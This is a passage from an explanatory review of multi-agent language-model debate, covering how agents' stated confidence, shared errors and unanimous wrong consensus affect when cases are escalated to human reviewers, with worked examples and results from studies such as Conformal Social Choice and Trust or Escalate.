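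These agents each had a side to defend and were estimating their chance of winning on topics without a right answer. Agents looking for a shared answer might behave differently. But if confidence rises on both sides, we can't use the increase to tell which side is right. It could also mislead a system like Yoa and colleagues', which ends the discussion once the leader seems certain.

Stated confidence can jump quickly, as an example from Zhu and colleagues shows. Asked for the phase of a moon that sets at noon, an agent chose "full" with a confidence of 3 out of 10. One of its four peers had the right answer, third quarter, with a confidence of 2. The agent switched to that answer with a confidence of 8, but still wrote that a full moon was possible.

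Confidence may also be less informative for some roles than for others. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one GPT-4o-mini agent argue for an essay's score and another criticise the argument. GPT-5-mini then rated the reasoning of both. Token probabilities had an average correlation of 0.34 with the ratings for the first agent but only 0.18 for the critic. For detecting serious failures such as invented evidence, the AUROC was 0.80 for the first agent and 0.63 for the critic. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the best. They did not test whether confidence predicted a correct final score. If the pattern holds elsewhere, weighting agents by confidence would work worst for the critic, whose job is to find mistakes.

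### Confidence on shared errors

An agent's confidence can track its correctness well on average and still fail where it matters most. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, of which 90 are ordinary and 10 contain a trap. On the ordinary questions it is right 80 percent of the time, with a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.5 when wrong. On the trap questions it is right only 20 percent of the time, with a confidence of 0.5 when right and 0.9 when wrong, because the wrong answer looks obvious.

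| Questions | Right, confidence 0.9 | Wrong, confidence 0.5 | Right, confidence 0.5 | Wrong, confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary | 72 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 with a trap | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Across all 100 questions, confidence averages 0.89 for right answers and 0.62 for wrong ones, but a threshold of 0.8 still keeps all 8 trap errors out of debate. It sends 20 questions to debate. Of these, 18 are ordinary errors that peers may well correct. The other 2 are trap questions that the agent got right, where copies of the same model will probably argue for the wrong answer. Weighting answers by confidence makes this worse, because right answers make up 20 percent of the answers to trap questions but only 12 percent of the total confidence in those answers.

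Raising the threshold above 0.9 would send all 100 questions to debate, but the agents would still share the misconception. Every confidence threshold therefore depends on confidence tracking correctness on the questions where the models share an error. None of these studies measured that separately. To check it, a study would need enough questions with known answers where most of the agents make the same error, and would have to compare confidence in right and wrong answers on those questions alone. The same condition applies to a threshold that sends doubtful cases to a person.

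## Passing doubtful cases to a human

Software can also use a confidence threshold to decide which cases to escalate, meaning that it withholds its automatic answer and passes the case to a human. Escalation reduces errors only if the software picks out cases that the agents got wrong and the human does better on them.

### When agreement hides the error

Disagreement is the obvious sign of a doubtful case. When a debate ends without agreement, the prototype in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* writes a report and recommends a stronger model, human review or more agents. But if all three agents agree on the wrong answer to the shop question, the prototype writes no such report.

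Shu measured how quickly debate removes disagreement that could warn of an error. Seven judges from different companies decided whether pieces of code were correct, and running the code showed who was right. On the 291 pieces with readable verdicts in every round, the judges were unanimous 39.5 percent of the time before the debate and 95.2 percent after one round. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Before the debate, at least one judge had dissented in two thirds of the cases the panel got wrong, but after three rounds every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu therefore recommends checking the judges' answers before they see one another's.

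When teams of different models debate exam questions, they also lose the warning that disagreement gives. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B answered ten-option questions in eight subjects, then exchanged answers three times. Their first answers differed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. The models had reached a wrong consensus on 14.2 percent of these after one exchange and on 23.9 percent (469) after three. Another 117 wrong consensuses came from questions on which the models had agreed from the start, for a total of 586.

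Debate still made the majority vote more accurate in every subject, with gains ranging from 0.8 points in psychology to 12.4 in engineering. But DeepSeek-R1 came within 2.5 points of the debate's accuracy in every subject just by reconsidering its own answers.

By the end of the debates, the agents agreed on 4,020 questions and were wrong on 14.6 percent of them. Escalating only the remaining disagreements would send 138 questions to a human and miss all 586 that the agents agreed on but got wrong.

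### From probabilities to a set of options

Wang and colleagues propose a system called Conformal Social Choice, which looks for doubt behind a shared answer. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the software averages them. Suppose a debate on the shop question, where B is right, ends like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Agent 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
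| Agent 3 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

All three agents favour A, so their consensus is wrong. But the average probability of B is 0.10, partly because Agent 2 still assigns it some probability.

The software uses questions with known answers to set a threshold for doubt, *q*. The agents debate these questions too, and each question gets a score of 1 minus the average probability they gave its right answer, so a higher score means they gave that answer less chance. With *n* known questions and an allowed miss rate of α, the software ranks the scores from lowest to highest and sets *q* to the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 questions and an α of 0.05, *q* is the 95th score.

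For a new question, every option with an average probability of at least 1 − *q* stays in the set. If *q* is 0.93, the cutoff is 0.07, so A and B both stay and the question goes to a human with those two options. If *q* is 0.80, only A stays, and the system answers A, which is wrong, without consulting a human. An empty set also goes to a human.

### What the guarantee covers

If a new question comes from the same source as the 99 known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls among the lowest 95 with a probability of 95 percent, and in those cases the right answer is in the set. For any round chosen in advance, the guarantee is

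P(the right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds even if the agents state poor probabilities, though the sets may then be too large to be useful.

The guarantee applies to the sets, not to the answers that the system acts on. Imagine that 90 of 100 sets contain every option, and so always include the right answer, while the other 10 contain one option each, which the system accepts automatically. If 5 of those 10 are wrong, the sets still contain the right answer 95 percent of the time, but half of the automatic answers are wrong. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it need not hold for a single case or for an especially hard group of cases.

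It doesn't cover early stopping either. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that acts as soon as only one option is left, so a wrong answer has four chances, one per round, to be that option. If the sets left out the right answer for a different 5 percent of questions in each round, they would leave it out at least once for 20 percent of questions.

Changed conditions, such as a new kind of question or an updated model, can invalidate the guarantee. An unlucky choice of known questions can also make the sets contain the right answer less often than guaranteed. Over 20 random choices, the sets contained it 94.4 to 95.6 percent of the time on average. But in a single run with a second team, where Amazon's Nova Pro replaced Qwen, the figure for physics was only 90.5 to 92.6 percent, depending on the round.

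### Errors caught and needless referrals

After the last round, with a target of 95 percent, the sets contained more than one option for 480 of the 586 wrong consensuses (81.9 percent) and about 1,095 of the 3,434 right ones (31.9 percent). If the system escalates these cases and acts on the remaining consensus answers, 4.3 percent of the answers it acts on are wrong, compared with 14.6 percent without escalation.

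In return, people have to review about 1,575 questions on which the agents agreed, and more than two of these referrals are needless for every error caught. Picking the same number at random would have caught about 230 errors, roughly half as many as the sets caught.

The results vary greatly by subject. The last two columns of the table show the results of a much simpler rule, which escalates a question if the average probability of the leading answer is below 0.95. All figures in the table are percentages.

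| Subject | Disputed questions ending in wrong consensus | Wrong consensuses flagged by sets | Right ones flagged by sets | Wrong consensuses flagged by simple rule | Right ones flagged by simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 34.8 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 88.3 | 75.3 |
| Psychology | 33.3 | 91.2 | 43.3 | 91.2 | 44.9 |
| Health | 31.7 | 88.1 | 69.3 | 82.1 | 53.4 |
| Economics | 25.9 | 62.0 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 25.7 |
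| Engineering | 24.0 | 88.0 | 41.1 | 83.1 | 25.6 |
| Chemistry | 19.1 | 82.5 | 18.8 | 77.8 | 10.5 |
| Physics | 16.0 | 70.7 | 8.4 | 69.0 | 10.0 |
| Mathematics | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 60.0 | 6.3 |
| All | 23.9 | 81.9 | 31.9 | 79.4 | 26.8 |

In mathematics, the team's majority answer was right 94 percent of the time. A set containing only the leading answer therefore almost meets the 95 percent target, so the software rarely needs to keep a second option. The software flagged only 4 of the 35 cases in which the team agreed on a wrong answer.

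In law, the majority answer was right only 67 percent of the time. To reach the target, the software had to keep every option with an average probability of at least 0.3 percent, which left 6.9 of the ten options on average. It flagged nearly every consensus, right or wrong. About 32 percent of the flagged consensuses were wrong, the same share as among all law consensuses, so flagging did almost nothing to identify the wrong ones.

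The early-stopping version escalated 93.8 percent of the law questions. Of the answers it gave before the last round, 90 percent were right, compared with 67.9 percent when debates stopped at agreement. But that 90 percent comes from only about 30 questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to selecting safer cases rather than better reasoning.

A stricter target makes the sets less useful. At 99 percent, the law sets contained 9.2 of the ten options on average. Debate also made the sets larger in all eight subjects at this target. In economics, they grew from 5.4 options before the debate to 7.3 after it. As the agents become more certain, they assign almost no probability to the right answer on questions they get wrong, so the cutoff has to drop.

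Overall, the simple rule did nearly as well as the sets. It caught about 15 fewer errors but made about 175 fewer needless referrals, and it doesn't need questions with known answers. It was far better at finding wrong consensuses in mathematics. The sets offer a formal guarantee and give the reviewer a list of candidate answers, though a list of two is more useful than a list of seven.

A rule based only on the answers from round 0 would take even less compute, because it needs three answers per question instead of twelve. Escalating every question with conflicting first answers would have caught 469 of the 586 wrong consensuses, or 80 percent. It would also have escalated about 1,400 questions that ended in a right consensus, more than the sets did.

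### Limiting errors among the answers used

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a guarantee for the verdicts of a single judge that compares two responses. The user chooses a target, such as 85 percent agreement with the human majority, and the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. The method ensures, with 90 percent probability in their tests, that the verdicts given meet the target.

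The software finds the threshold by starting with a very strict one and lowering it step by step, testing each on cases that people have already judged. At each step it counts the judge's errors among verdicts whose confidence is above the threshold and calculates the highest plausible error rate. If 5 of 100 confident verdicts are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 9 percent. The software stops lowering the threshold before this upper limit exceeds the allowed rate. When Jung and colleagues relied on the observed rate instead, GPT-4 stayed within the allowed rate in only about half of their trials.

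One method measures a judge model's confidence by showing it several sets of human preferences, one set at a time, and averaging the probabilities it gives. This average tracked agreement with people better than asking the judge to state its confidence as a number. A model that is cheaper to run judges first, and a stronger one takes over when the first model's confidence is too low. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the method gives no verdict.

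On conversations with chatbots, this system judged 63.2 percent of cases and met a target of 85 percent agreement with people in 91 percent of 1,000 trials. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people only about 78 percent of the time. On summaries, the system judged 55.7 percent of cases and met a 90 percent target in 90.8 percent of trials.

The system therefore declined to judge more than a third of the cases, and people also disagreed about these more often. On average, 82 percent of human annotators sided with the majority on the chatbot cases that the system declined, compared with 90 percent on those it judged. A single reviewer's opinion does not settle such cases.

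Passing a doubtful case to another model also brings back the problem of shared errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of JEV, a judge that returns only decisions, with three other low-priced judges. The others repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so starting with JEV and escalating to them saved money but was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

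*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the approach to questions of fact. A judge model first assesses an answer without outside sources. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and judges again, and if its confidence is still too low, it leaves the case for human review. With an allowed error rate of 20 percent, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted about 45 percent of answers to trivia questions without searching. The proof applies to two thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the standard method picks the best pair from many on the same data. The paper therefore also reports a more cautious version that corrects for choosing among many pairs.

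These systems use single judges, but their method for setting a threshold could work with the average probabilities from a debate. It would then limit the error rate among the answers acted on, which Conformal Social Choice does not do.

### Whether the human does better

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Badshah and colleagues had people review the escalated cases. Flagging an error helps only if the reviewer then corrects it. About 70 percent of the 1,575 consensus answers that Conformal Social Choice flagged were correct, so a reviewer who is right less often than that on the same questions would increase the total number of errors. These are difficult exam questions with ten options, so the reviewer would probably have to be a specialist.

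In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge whether claims about COVID-19 are true with the help of AI. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and in others a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time. Participants could question the AI.

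Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after hearing a single adviser. Debate had a clear advantage over the adviser among people with mainstream views, but its smaller advantage among sceptics could be due to chance. Mainstream participants abandoned a right answer in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with an adviser. Even after a debate, participants were wrong on about three claims in ten, and they were overconfident, especially when they felt most certain.

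A reviewer who reads a wrong consensus is more like the people with a single adviser, because no agent still defends the right answer. When participants began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent ended with the right answer. Among those with mainstream views, 40 percent did.

The more recent study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found the same contrast for little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but did not improve after advice from a single adviser. That is still low for questions with two options, although the researchers had deliberately recruited many people who started with a false belief about the topic. A weighted vote among several people worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

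The review sessions run by Rahman and colleagues lasted about 11 minutes on average. At that pace, reviewing the 1,575 referrals would take about 290 hours, or about 36 minutes of review time for each wrong consensus among them.

### When the whole panel agrees

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) distinguishes two reasons people may defer to a group of agents. They may want to fit in, or they may infer that the group has valid information. A human reviewer has little reason to want to fit in with software, but may well take the agents' agreement as evidence.

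Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI systems and could change their answer. The table shows, in percent, what people who saw advice from three systems did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

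| Task | Kept a right answer, panel unanimous | Kept a right answer, panel split | Switched to the right answer, panel unanimous | Switched to the right answer, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21 | 60 | 90 | 46 |
| Reoffending | 42 | 75 | 54 | 31 |
| Dating | 32 | 65 | 59 | 37 |

Unanimity made people more likely to follow the panel, whether the panel was right or wrong. Their confidence also rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice.

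In this experiment, following a unanimous panel was often sensible. Each adviser was a decision tree that was right 70 percent of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. The advisers did not read one another's predictions, so their agreement was better evidence that they were right than agreement after a debate would be. Decisions about income and dating were also more accurate with three advisers than with one. But a reviewer who sees only the final answers of a debate cannot tell whether the agents reached them independently.

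Dissent alone doesn't solve the problem. With one dissenter among five advisers, people switched to the majority's answer on reoffending in 38 percent of cases instead of 67. But they also switched less often when the majority was right, in 35 percent of cases instead of 68. When the panel split three to two, its advice did not improve accuracy on any task.

Asking reviewers to answer before they see the advice is not enough either, because all the participants did so and many still gave up correct answers. Showing reviewers the agents' answers from round 0 instead of the final transcript may help more. In the debates run by Wang and colleagues, those answers would have revealed a disagreement behind four out of five wrong consensuses.
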